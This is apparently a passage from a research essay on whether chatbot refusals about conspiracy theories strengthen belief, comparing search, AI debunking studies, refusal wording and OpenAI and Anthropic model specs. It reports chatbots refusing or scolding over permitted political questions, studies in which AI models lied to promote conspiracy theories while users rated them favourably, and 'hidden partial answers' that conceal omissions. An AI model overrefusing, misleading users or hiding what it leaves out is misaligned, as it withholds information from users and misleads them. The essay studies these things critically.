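Belief increased mainly among people who got poor search results. Those who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites believed the false articles 0.29 standard deviations more than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed the articles about as much as people who hadn't searched. The experiment didn't assign search results at random, though, so people who got bad ones may have been easier to mislead in the first place.

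Aslett and colleagues think the cause is partly "data voids", which are search terms for which hardly any reliable pages exist. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable publishers had no reason to use. Unreliable sites appeared in the results for 63% of searches that included "engineered famine" and for none that included "famine" without "engineered".

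When people pasted the headline or web address of a false article into their search, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. But only about 9% of searches were of this kind, so people had used their own words in about three quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site. *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper, recommends teaching people which search terms to use and how to recognise good sources, rather than just telling them to search.

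These experiments call into question general advice such as "Try Google Search", which Gemini gave people who asked about political rumours. If Ruth first read about the Harlow Ridge fire on a forum, she may well search in the forum's words, such as "Harlow Ridge arson cover-up", which might lead her to whoever made up the phrase. Searching for "Harlow Ridge fire cause" would probably lead her to news reports instead.

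Still, the participants had just read an article that presented the claim as news, whereas a chatbot user may have heard only a vague rumour and so have less to confirm. The most recent of these searches were done in 2021, and search engines have changed a lot since then.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online, by about a third of a standard deviation. That study is much smaller than those by Aslett and colleagues, and it compared the same people before and after searching, so part of the drop may have come from people reconsidering the videos rather than from the search. But it is a reason to doubt that searching always strengthens belief in misinformation.

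### Chatbots against search engines

A user who searches may still get an answer written by AI, because search engines often put an AI summary above the links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots, summaries and ordinary links. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access and to the largest search engines.

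The chatbots rebutted the false story in about three-quarters of cases. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot said the question was based on a mistake.

The chatbots also let a false story go completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The test was lenient on the search engines. They failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically, so one good link at the bottom was enough to pass, even though many people would never click on it.

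The AI summaries did worse than both. Google's summaries rebutted most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected to the method, saying that such questions are rare and that some of the failed replies gave useful context and links.

NPR tested the tools' answers, not their effect on people's beliefs, so its results aren't directly comparable with the experiments on searching. But they suggest that a chatbot that sends people to a search engine is now often sending them to a worse source. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to rely on an internet search instead of AI, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate. He thinks people should compare the tools with what voters would otherwise do, and few voters will spend hours researching candidates in a government office.

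### When nobody answers a false claim

If Ruth doesn't search at all, the claim she read on the forum stays unanswered. Schmid and Betsch (2019) tested a similar situation in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*. In six experiments, participants heard or read a discussion with a science denier. Before and after, they reported their attitudes and intentions towards something that science supports, such as vaccination. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers randomly decided whether a science advocate was there to respond and what kind of rebuttal the advocate gave. Some advocates corrected the facts, some exposed the denier's rhetorical tricks, and some did both.

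When there was no advocate, the denier made people's attitudes and intentions worse. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the damage, and using both together was not clearly better than using one. But as the reading app Pocket notes in an article on the study, people who heard the denier and a good reply were still worse off than if they had heard neither.

The rebuttals didn't backfire, even among groups that seemed likely to resist them, such as American conservatives. Betsch told Scientific American that fear of a backfire had kept some people from debating science deniers. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who wasn't involved, said in the same article that researchers may once have been "overselling the backfire effect".

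In these experiments the denier did the harm, and the advocate's absence left it in place. The experiments therefore show how much harm an unanswered claim does, but not whether silence adds to that harm. The audience also hadn't asked the absent advocate a question, and had no particular reason to think that someone was stopping the advocate from speaking. If a refusal makes Ruth suspicious, that effect would add to the one measured here.

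The participants also weren't committed to the denier's view. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, a follow-up study, used the same scenario, about a vaccine for an invented disease, dysomeria. It avoided recruiting science deniers because they are less willing to change their minds and the strategies would probably have failed with them. Many researchers used to think the same about people who believe conspiracy theories.

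### Arguing with believers

In the two original debunking experiments (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI argued against people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* reports that belief fell by unusually large amounts (0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations) and that the effect was still there two months later.

*Just the Facts* reports two further experiments, with 2,193 American believers in total, that tried to find out why this works. The first changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

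| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| People knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
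| People gave their first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI used no facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts, clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI mostly told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think about the victims of the event. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Most groups had only about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, and some of the other changes may have had smaller effects that it missed.

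Of these versions, the one without facts is the most like a refusal that only calls a claim a conspiracy theory. Belief fell slightly in this group, but it should have risen if simply contradicting believers hardened their views. That is mildly reassuring, but an AI that spends several minutes acknowledging someone's feelings is much friendlier than one that says "I don't discuss conspiracy theories."

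The second experiment tested whether people need a conversation at all:

| What people got | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| A full conversation about their theory | 14.6 points |
| One message about their theory | 11.8 points |
| A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 points |

After allowing for the small fall in the unrelated group, one message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation (plausible range 58% to 101%). A chatbot could therefore avoid a long argument and still achieve much of the effect with a single reply.

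These results don't fit well with Sunstein and Vermeule's description of conspiracy theories as self-sealing. The most convinced participants changed their minds about as much as the others, and people whose friends and family shared the theory also became less sure of it. Across three experiments, the effect was smaller for people who distrusted AI, but it was still about 11 points for those well below average in trust. (The question was about new AI technologies in general, and people who suspect a particular company of a cover-up might be harder to persuade.)

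But most believers kept their belief. In the second experiment, the average rating after a full conversation was still 66 out of 100. About 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat.

### A conversation or a list of facts

An AI can draw on decades of research to answer questions about the moon landing, but much less information is available a few days after a shooting. Costello and colleagues tested AI conversations in that situation twice, first after the attempt on Trump's life and then in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Their experiments also tested the effect of giving people the facts without a conversation.

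Besides the groups that talked to the AI about their own theory or about something unrelated, there was one that read a list of 15 facts with citations from news organisations. Subtracting one comparison from another gives the effect of the list:

| Belief | Fall after a conversation, compared with unrelated chat | Fall after the list, compared with unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory about the Kirk killing | 7.5 points | 1.0 points |
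| There is a cover-up or conspiracy (Kirk) | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Own theory about the Trump shooting | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy (Trump) | 7.0 points | 3.8 points |

Most of the list's effects are small enough to be due to chance. The list did better on trust in the official explanation of the Kirk killing, which it raised by about 3 points. The conversation raised that trust by 5 points, but the difference between the two could also be due to chance.

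The list is probably the best guide to the effect of a short, standard factual reply or a link to a good page. It had less than a fifth of the conversation's effect on people's own theories, whereas the single message in *Just the Facts* had about four-fifths. An obvious explanation is that the AI wrote the message in response to the reader's own reasons. Someone who thinks the Secret Service let the gunman onto the roof may not care about 15 facts if none of them concerns the roof. But the two studies used different theories and models, so the comparison is rough.

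The Trump experiment also undermines one reason for refusing political questions, that AI can't handle them. It began three days after the shooting, while Meta's assistant was declining to discuss the attack. Little was known about the gunman, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on caution. It told people that an unanswered question isn't a sign of a plot, and asked what evidence would change their minds. The AI was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger relative of the Gemini model that refused so many political questions that November, so the companies had apparently chosen to block questions their technology could handle.

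The debunking conversations showed some signs of a longer effect. Two months after the Trump experiment, police found another gunman on Trump's property. People who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. But after the Kirk experiment, an equivalent follow-up about a shooting at a church found no such effect.

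### The case for refusing

An AI that answers will sometimes be wrong, most obviously about recent events. In the Kirk experiment, the AI told people that Kirk had not been murdered in 34 of about 1,000 debunking conversations, or roughly 3%. Leaving those conversations out didn't noticeably change the immediate results. Meta's assistant made the same mistake when it called the attempt on Trump's life fictional, but the model in the Kirk experiment was newer and had instructions to argue from evidence.

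Elections are another risky subject. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude became more willing to answer questions about the 2026 US midterms, and that a study found nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Someone who relies on an outdated registration deadline can lose the chance to vote. For questions like this, referring people to the election office is better than guessing, and very few will see the referral as a cover-up.

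An AI might also persuade people of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. In the paper's four studies, mentioned earlier, people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told an AI to argue for or against it, and in most versions allowed the AI to lie.

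| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

An AI can promote a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it can debunk one. In the first study, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it, and their trust in AI rose more, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem.

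The effect was reversible. People in the first study later had another conversation, in which they learned that the AI had misled them and went through its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This suggests that people respond well to corrections, but they are unlikely to receive one outside an experiment.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the effect, partly because the model then sometimes failed to argue for the theory and occasionally talked people out of it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

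When told to promote the theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The researchers measured belief before and after, so the refusals provide a small, unplanned test of how refusing affects belief. But if the groups were of equal size, only about 25 people got a refusal, far too few to detect an effect of a point or two.

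These results strongly support refusing to *promote* a conspiracy theory, but give much weaker support for refusing to discuss one, because the AI was instructed to mislead people and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't. Suppose that a good answer lowers belief by 12.1 points and a bad one raises it by 13.6, as in the first study, and that a refusal changes nothing. Refusing would then leave average belief lower than answering only if more than 47% of answers were bad. In NPR's test, only about a quarter of replies failed to rebut the false story, and most of those were probably less persuasive than replies from an AI instructed to deceive.

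The case for answering is weaker when the user doesn't believe the theory. Someone whose belief starts at 5 out of 100 can fall by at most 5 points. If a bad answer still raised her belief by 13.6 points, refusing would be better when more than 27% of answers were bad. A bad answer would probably raise it by less, because sceptics should be harder to persuade than the undecided people in these studies. But a company whose users are mostly sceptical still has less to gain from answering than the results for believers suggest.

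### Spreading claims that few people have heard

Another worry is that discussing an obscure claim makes it better known. This seems reasonable for a newspaper, which might introduce a rumour to a million readers. But a chatbot replies to one person, who has usually heard the claim already if she is asking about it. An open question such as "What are people saying about the Harlow Ridge fire?" is an exception, because the answer could include theories she had never come across, though a search engine might show her the same ones.

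No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from the last of the four studies by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share willing to post against it rose by 22, so about as many people as before would still have mentioned it. When the AI argued for the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by at most 9 points.

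These were posts people said they would share, and all the participants already knew the theory. The results suggest that a good rebuttal wouldn't lead believers to post much more, but they don't show what happens when someone first hears of a theory from a chatbot.

Obscure claims are also the ones that chatbots are most likely to get wrong. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is a good reason for caution about a rumour that started yesterday. But search engines have the same weakness, so a refusal that sends the user to Google helps only if the user gives up or waits until better information is available.

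### How ordinary conversations differ

In the debunking experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue against the theory. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, but this may not matter much. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that aimed only to inform was about as effective as one that aimed to persuade, although it still had instructions to give counterarguments. In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit and NPR's test, chatbots usually rebutted false claims without being told to. But both looked only at first replies, and a chatbot might give way when a believer argues back.

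A bigger difference is that the AI in these experiments knew why each person believed the theory. Ruth would more likely type a single line, such as "Did the power company start the fire?", and a chatbot that doesn't know about the forum post can't answer the post's claims. Its reply might be closer to the list of facts than to the tailored message. Believers' confidence in the theory could then fall by a point or two rather than ten, unless the conversation went on long enough for them to explain their reasons.

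The participants were also paid volunteers who didn't know when they signed up that the studies were about conspiracy theories, so the sample wasn't limited to people who enjoy arguing about them. But the most committed believers may not take online surveys at all, and payment gave those who did take part a reason to stay until the end. Even so, in the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none in the group that read the list. Costello and colleagues counted people who quit as not having changed their minds. Without payment, far more people might leave as soon as a chatbot disagreed with them.

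Costello and colleagues say it is a substantial challenge to get people to talk to an AI about conspiracy theories. A person who asks a chatbot about one has started that conversation herself. She may be more curious than the average believer and therefore easier to persuade, or she may just want the chatbot to agree with her. If it refuses, it loses what could be a rare chance to change her mind.

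## Wording a refusal to reduce the effect

A chatbot sometimes has to decline to answer, because it doesn't know the answer or because the answer would help someone build a weapon, but its maker can still influence how it declines. Seven features of a refusal seem likely to matter, and each should weaken at least one of the ways a refusal could strengthen a belief.

No published experiment appears to have tested how any of these wording features affects belief in a claim that a chatbot declined to discuss, so the grades below describe the best related evidence. "Belief" means researchers measured what people believed afterwards. "Ratings" means they measured what people thought of a reply. "Theory" means the feature follows from an account of reactance or inference, perhaps with some support from research that didn't involve chatbots.

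| Feature | Route it should weaken | Grade | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true and specific reason | Inference of suppression | Ratings | A reason made rare refusals less unsatisfying |
| A statement of what the chatbot can discuss | Reactance | Ratings | People preferred redirections to direct refusals |
| A factual summary of the claim | Inference of suppression, and what the user finds next | Belief | Facts lowered belief in full answers, mostly when the AI tailored them |
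| No reproach | Reactance | Ratings | Polite corrections caused less anger than blunt ones |
| Acknowledging the user's right to judge | Reactance | Theory | Reminders of choice helped in health messages |
| Named sources | What the user finds next | Theory | People who got poor search results believed false stories more |
| Consistency across similar topics | Inference of suppression | Theory | People noticed when Meta AI treated two topics differently |

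### Reasons, limits and sources

The most useful reason to give for a refusal is one that would apply equally if the claim were false. "For safety reasons" could cover anything, so the user learns little from it. "I don't name private individuals as suspects before the police do" is specific enough that the user can test it by asking about another crime.

The reason given for a refusal also has to be true. Meta AI's excuse about out-of-date information looked like a lie once someone asked about the Harris campaign. Companies can't easily guarantee that a reason is true if the model writes it, because models sometimes cite policies that don't exist.

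If a chatbot discusses accusations against campers but refuses to discuss accusations against power companies, no wording will make the difference look innocent. The chatbot's developer could make it consistent by refusing both kinds of question or answering both. Answering both is usually better, since refusing more questions deprives people of harmless answers.

A restriction looks smaller when the chatbot also says what it can discuss, as in "I can't say who was to blame, but I can explain what investigators have published about the cause." A smaller restriction should cause less resentment, though the evidence for this is weak. The offer also has to be relevant, because help with a different topic would not restore anything Ruth wanted.

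A factual summary has the strongest evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from chatbots that answered in full. A few standard sentences in a refusal wouldn't be tailored to the reader, so they would probably work more like the list of facts that Costello and colleagues tested, which lowered belief by only about a point. A chatbot that can summarise the evidence also has less reason to refuse. If it can tell Ruth that investigators found a fallen power line, it has answered most of her question and may only need to withhold an employee's name.

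Naming sources in a refusal should help most when the user would otherwise search using believers' terms. The source must be one the user could accept. A link to the power company's statement wouldn't persuade Ruth, but the investigators' report might, unless she thinks the investigators are involved too. Researchers don't seem to have measured how many users follow such links after a refusal.

### Blunt, polite and "leaky" corrections

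Some of the best evidence on tone comes from *Polite But Boring?*, in which a chatbot corrected the plans of 158 people. Some corrections were blunt, some were polite, and some used "verbal leakage", in which the chatbot seemed to let its real opinion slip and then took it back. For example, it called one person's planned purchase "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV". The researchers hoped such slips would make the chatbot seem spontaneous and sincere.

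| Style | Anger (1–7) | Surprise (1–7) | Persuasiveness (1–7) | Answers in which people said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 22% |

One researcher produced the last column by sorting people's written answers without knowing which style each person had seen. The plans were imaginary, so these answers show what people thought they would do. The polite messages also put their advice as suggestions or questions and, judging from the published examples, were often longer, so the experiment can't show whether the politeness, the phrasing or the length reduced the anger.

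People called the polite chatbot bland, generic and monotone, and one expected to "probably just forget about it". A few found it patronising. But people who used it were about as likely as everyone else to agree that the message had grabbed their attention and made them think, and they rated it the most persuasive of the three. Boredom may matter more over months of use than in an eight-minute experiment.

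Being forgettable could even be an advantage for a refusal. If Ruth finds it dull and moves on, it has done no harm to her beliefs. Dullness is a bigger problem for a factual answer, which can correct a belief only if she reads it.

Verbal leakage seems a terrible way to refuse because it is meant to suggest that the chatbot thinks something it isn't supposed to say, which a suspicious user already believes. The "David Mayer" error accidentally gave a similar impression when ChatGPT began to answer and then deleted the text.

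The blunt style also produced a clear example of a boomerang in behaviour. One participant wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Similarly, someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss a fire could share a rumour about arson to spite the chatbot's maker, while still thinking the rumour is probably false.

All of this evidence concerns advice, and the studies of refusals that *Polite But Boring?* cites are less favourable to politeness. In one, people thought softer words such as "could" and "may" made a friend's refusal more polite, but those words didn't necessarily stop anyone from asking again. In another, people generally thought a robot should respond to an inappropriate request directly and formally. So a refusal may need to avoid reproach but not directness, and "I can't name the employees involved" could be both plain and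 inoffensive.

### Reminding people that the choice is theirs

Researchers have tried to reduce reactance by adding a sentence that tells people they are free to choose, such as "the decision is yours". *Polite But Boring?* describes an experiment in which people made a direct request and then told listeners they could refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than either a plain direct request or a polite one, and were more likely to comply.

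The reminder can come before or after the message. In *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages*, Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues (2022) had 394 people read a message about exercise or nutrition in more or less controlling language, with a reminder of choice at the start, at the end, or not at all. Controlling language caused less reactance with a reminder than without one, and the position of the reminder made no difference. Lower reactance went with better attitudes towards the advice, and so with stronger intentions to follow it, and this was still true a week later.

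The persistence is encouraging, since many studies of reactance stop after a few minutes. But the researchers inferred an indirect benefit from a chain running from reminder to reactance to attitude to intention, and only the first link was tested with random assignment.

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) notes that a reminder of choice at the end of a message helps mainly when the message is forcefully worded. Warning people in advance that a message might irritate them works mainly when the wording is mild. A reminder of choice would therefore probably do little for a mild refusal, and a company might do better to remove forceful wording than to add a reminder to offset it.

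Jokes are a riskier remedy. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports an experiment with 190 Americans who had not finished their COVID-19 vaccinations in April 2021. They read a post that seemed to come from the US public health agency. It contained either a polite request to get vaccinated or a statement that they "MUST", and some versions added a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child had nothing to fear from the ingredients. The joke did not make the forceful version feel less threatening. People who found it funny felt less reactance, but the joke also raised reactance independently of how funny they found it, and this effect was about twice as large. Perhaps it seemed disrespectful to people with real doubts. A chatbot that joked about tinfoil hats while declining to discuss a conspiracy theory would take the same risk.

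Telling someone she is free to make up her own mind fits unwelcome advice better than a refusal. Advice leaves her with every option she had before, so the reminder is accurate. A refusal withholds information, and the reminder doesn't supply it. Ruth might find it rather hollow, or take it to mean that the evidence about the fire is evenly balanced, when it isn't. The reminder makes more sense beside something she can judge, such as "The investigators' report is public, and you can see whether their reasoning convinces you."

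### How models phrase refusals now

In a taxonomy published in August 2026, Li and colleagues found that models OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. None of the 16 models they studied softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I'm not sure I should", and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation specific to the request before saying no.

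Older refusals usually apologized, but the apology was of little use without an explanation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, nearly always gave a reason, and in 92% of cases it was an ethical one. Users now get a reason but no apology, and the reason often criticizes their request.

Refusals were least judgmental when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, but about 40% of those still presented it as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of people already in distress. They also found refusals that sounded caring but were insulting. When someone asked where to stab a person to cause the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional. That may be sensible advice for someone who asks about stabbing people, but similar advice to someone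 who asked about a cover-up would imply that believing in conspiracies is an illness.

The models did better at offering alternatives. About 55% of refusals offered help with another topic or request, and 39% provided some safer information or a resource. The taxonomy records whether a refusal included these but not how useful they were, so a vague offer of help counts the same as a good one.

These were replies to harmful requests, and a model would probably sound gentler about the Harlow Ridge fire. But the pattern is roughly the opposite of the approach that would work best according to reactance theory. The models often offer an alternative, which should help a little, but they also reproach people a lot, and reproach seems the feature most likely to annoy someone who asked in good faith.

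### Partial answers that hide what they leave out

Partial compliance avoids reproaching the user, and users dislike it less than any other way of withholding information. It is also the least honest way, because it depends on the user not noticing that anything is missing.

A user who notices that a chatbot has evaded her question has more reason for suspicion than if it had openly refused. An open refusal may only reflect a routine rule about a whole topic, which a company has no reason to hide. A vague answer that avoids her specific question looks like an attempt to hide that anything was left out. She could easily be wrong, since models also give vague answers when they can't produce a better one. But if she already suspected a cover-up, she now has an example of the chatbot concealing something, and she can reasonably wonder what else it has concealed.

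Whether hiding the limit of a partial answer does less harm than stating it depends on how many readers notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating the limit makes readers 1 point more convinced of a claim on average, because a few take it as a clue. Suppose also that hiding the limit makes readers who notice it 10 points more convinced and doesn't affect the rest. Hiding it then does less harm on average if fewer than 10% of readers notice.

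That calculation understates the harm of hiding. People who use chatbots a lot learn to recognise evasive replies, so the share who notice should grow with time. A single user who notices can also post the reply beside a fuller answer from a rival chatbot, and thousands of people who never asked the question will see the difference. A user who has caught the chatbot hiding something also has a reason to discount its honest rebuttals of other claims later.

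An open partial answer gives the same general information but identifies what is left out. For example, the chatbot might write, "The fire started where a power line fell in high wind. I'm leaving out the names of the workers who inspected the line, because they are private individuals and no one has accused them of a crime." Ruth knows what is missing and why, and she can tell that it wouldn't settle whether the fire was arson. The main advantage of partial compliance is that most people don't realise they have met a limit. An open partial answer lacks this advantage, so the chatbot's satisfaction scores might fall.

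No study seems to have compared partial answers with and without a sentence noting that they are incomplete. Researchers could give people the same partial answer with or without that sentence, then show half of each group a fuller answer from another chatbot. The important result would be the belief ratings of people who discovered a hidden omission.

The one clear exception to being open about what a refusal leaves out is when naming the missing detail would reveal it, as with confidential instructions. This hardly ever applies to questions about conspiracy theories.

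### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups its guidance under five values because more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Refusing by leaving something out without saying so fits badly with two of these values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

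Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the detailed style rules, so the tone of a refusal may depend more on the model's own judgement than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Unlike a question about chemtrails, deciding how much to say about a dangerous detail can be a hard case.

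The October 2025 version instructs the model to say so explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, with some exceptions for confidential information. In it, OpenAI (2025) also promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, with more disclosure if local law or special instructions change that behaviour significantly. This is close to what the Oversight Board has asked for. But OpenAI only encourages outside developers to follow these principles, so a user who gets a refusal from a shop's or newspaper's chatbot running on the same model may have no such promise to rely on.

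OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record that in September 2025 the company changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can instead of just declining. OpenAI expected this to make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent. A safe completion is transparent only if the model mentions the limit, which makes it an open partial answer rather than partial compliance. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in questions about conspiracies.

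OpenAI discourages its models from lecturing users. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a cigarette company, the model should write it, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The same principle would let someone ask about a conspiracy theory without having to prove good intentions.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the Spec, supports people's freedom to explore and debate contested topics without arbitrary restrictions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, that version also prohibits steering users by omitting or playing down important perspectives. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule "No topic is off limits", with an exception for the hard safety rules. This rule is a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's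 levels of authority, and a developer can override it implicitly. A chatbot that won't discuss elections can therefore still be following the Spec.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is firmer about openness. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should make clear that it is declining, and passing off a deliberately watered-down answer as a full one counts as a kind of dishonesty. Even when a developer has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic lists unrequested moralising as a familiar form of excessive caution. It wants Claude to be balanced and use neutral terms on contested questions, but to say plainly when the evidence on a factual question is clear.

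The constitution doesn't require Claude to give a reason every time it declines, which is sensible when the reason would itself reveal something harmful. In other cases, giving a reason should do most to stop users from inventing a worse one, and a refusal that omits it loses that benefit. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and the refusals that Li and colleagues collected suggest that declining without reproaching the user, at least, is harder for a model than the documents make it seem.

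### Four replies about chemtrails

Believers in chemtrails think that the white lines behind aircraft contain chemicals that somebody is secretly spraying. Suppose that a user asks a chatbot, "Who is covering up chemtrails?" The question assumes that chemtrails exist and that there is a cover-up, so naming anyone would mean accepting two false claims. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

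| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Scolding refusal | "Chemtrails are a harmful conspiracy theory, and I won't help spread misinformation. Please think more critically about what you read." |
| Redirection | "I can't discuss that topic, but you can find information with a search engine." |
| Open factual answer | "Nobody is, as far as the evidence shows, because there's no good evidence that chemtrails exist. The lines are contrails: water vapour from the engines freezes in cold air. They last seconds or hours depending on how humid the air is. In a 2016 survey, 76 of 77 atmospheric scientists and geochemists said they had found no evidence of secret spraying. Cloud seeding is real, but it's a different and public activity. If a particular photo or test result made you wonder, I can go through it with you." |

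The direct refusal takes no side, so it gives the user nothing to defy, and she may feel only mild annoyance. But she asked who was hiding something, and a refusal to answer is what her theory predicts. Because chatbots normally discuss chemtrails, this refusal is also better evidence of special treatment than a routine one would be. A clumsy filter is still a much more likely explanation than a plot. If she then searches for "chemtrails", she should find plenty of rebuttals, because scientists and fact-checkers use the word too. That makes the refusal less dangerous here than it would be for a new rumour whose terms only believers use.

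The scolding refusal at least states that the claim is false, but it offers no evidence and implies that the user is gullible, and perhaps harmful, for asking. Now that she knows the chatbot's position, she can defy it by believing more firmly, although friendly contradiction without evidence didn't have that effect in *Just the Facts*. She may also feel shut out and look for people who will take the question seriously, many of whom will be believers. A curious user who had never believed in chemtrails would probably just be offended.

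The effect of the redirection depends a lot on what follows "but". The first half directly refuses the whole topic, which raises the same suspicion. The second half gives her advice she didn't need, and the sources she finds will depend on her search terms. Naming the 2016 survey would improve it, though if the chatbot can point to a survey that answers her question, it is hard to see why it can't say what the survey found. Pointing to a government web page would be worse, because many believers think the government is doing the spraying.

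The open factual answer gives her no refusal to interpret. It can still annoy her by contradicting her, and a committed believer can treat the denial as part of the cover-up. But it doesn't criticise her for asking, and it acknowledges that cloud seeding happens. She may have heard about cloud seeding already, and a flat denial would seem to hide it. The final offer could matter more than the facts, because the chatbot can't address her own reasons until she gives them.

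### When a detail has to stay out

Now suppose that she replies, "So could someone poison a city from an airliner? Which chemical would they use, how much, and how would they spray it?" She may only be checking whether chemtrails are feasible, but the full answer could help someone attack people, and no good wording would make it safe to give. Five replies are possible this time, because the chatbot can also leave things out without saying so:

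| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Scolding refusal | "Asking how to poison a city is deeply wrong. If you are having thoughts of hurting people, please speak to a mental health professional." |
| Redirection | "I can't help with that. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons publishes general information about chemical weapons." |
| Hidden partial answer | "Many factors affect how substances travel through the air, including altitude, wind and humidity." |
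| Open partial answer | "It would be a very poor method. Anything released at an airliner's height would drift a long way and become extremely thin before it reached the ground. I'm leaving out which chemicals, how much and what equipment, because those details could help someone hurt people. I'd leave them out whether or not chemtrails were real." |

The direct refusal would be reasonable if she had asked only for the recipe. After a conversation about chemtrails, however, she may think the chatbot is refusing to say whether the spraying is possible, and conclude that it is possible and that she has got too close to the truth.

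The scolding reply treats her as a suspect. It resembles the falsely caring refusals that Li and colleagues found, and someone trying to test a conspiracy theory has good reason to resent it. It also doesn't answer her question about feasibility. The redirection is politer and names a real source, but general information about chemical weapons won't tell her whether an airliner could dose a city. She would have to work that out alone or ask someone else, perhaps on a forum about chemtrails.

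She might accept the hidden partial answer as a dull reply to a technical question. But she asked three specific things, so she will probably notice that the answer is incomplete if she rereads her message. If she asks again and gets another paragraph about wind, she will know the chatbot is avoiding the question, and it will have given her no innocent explanation.

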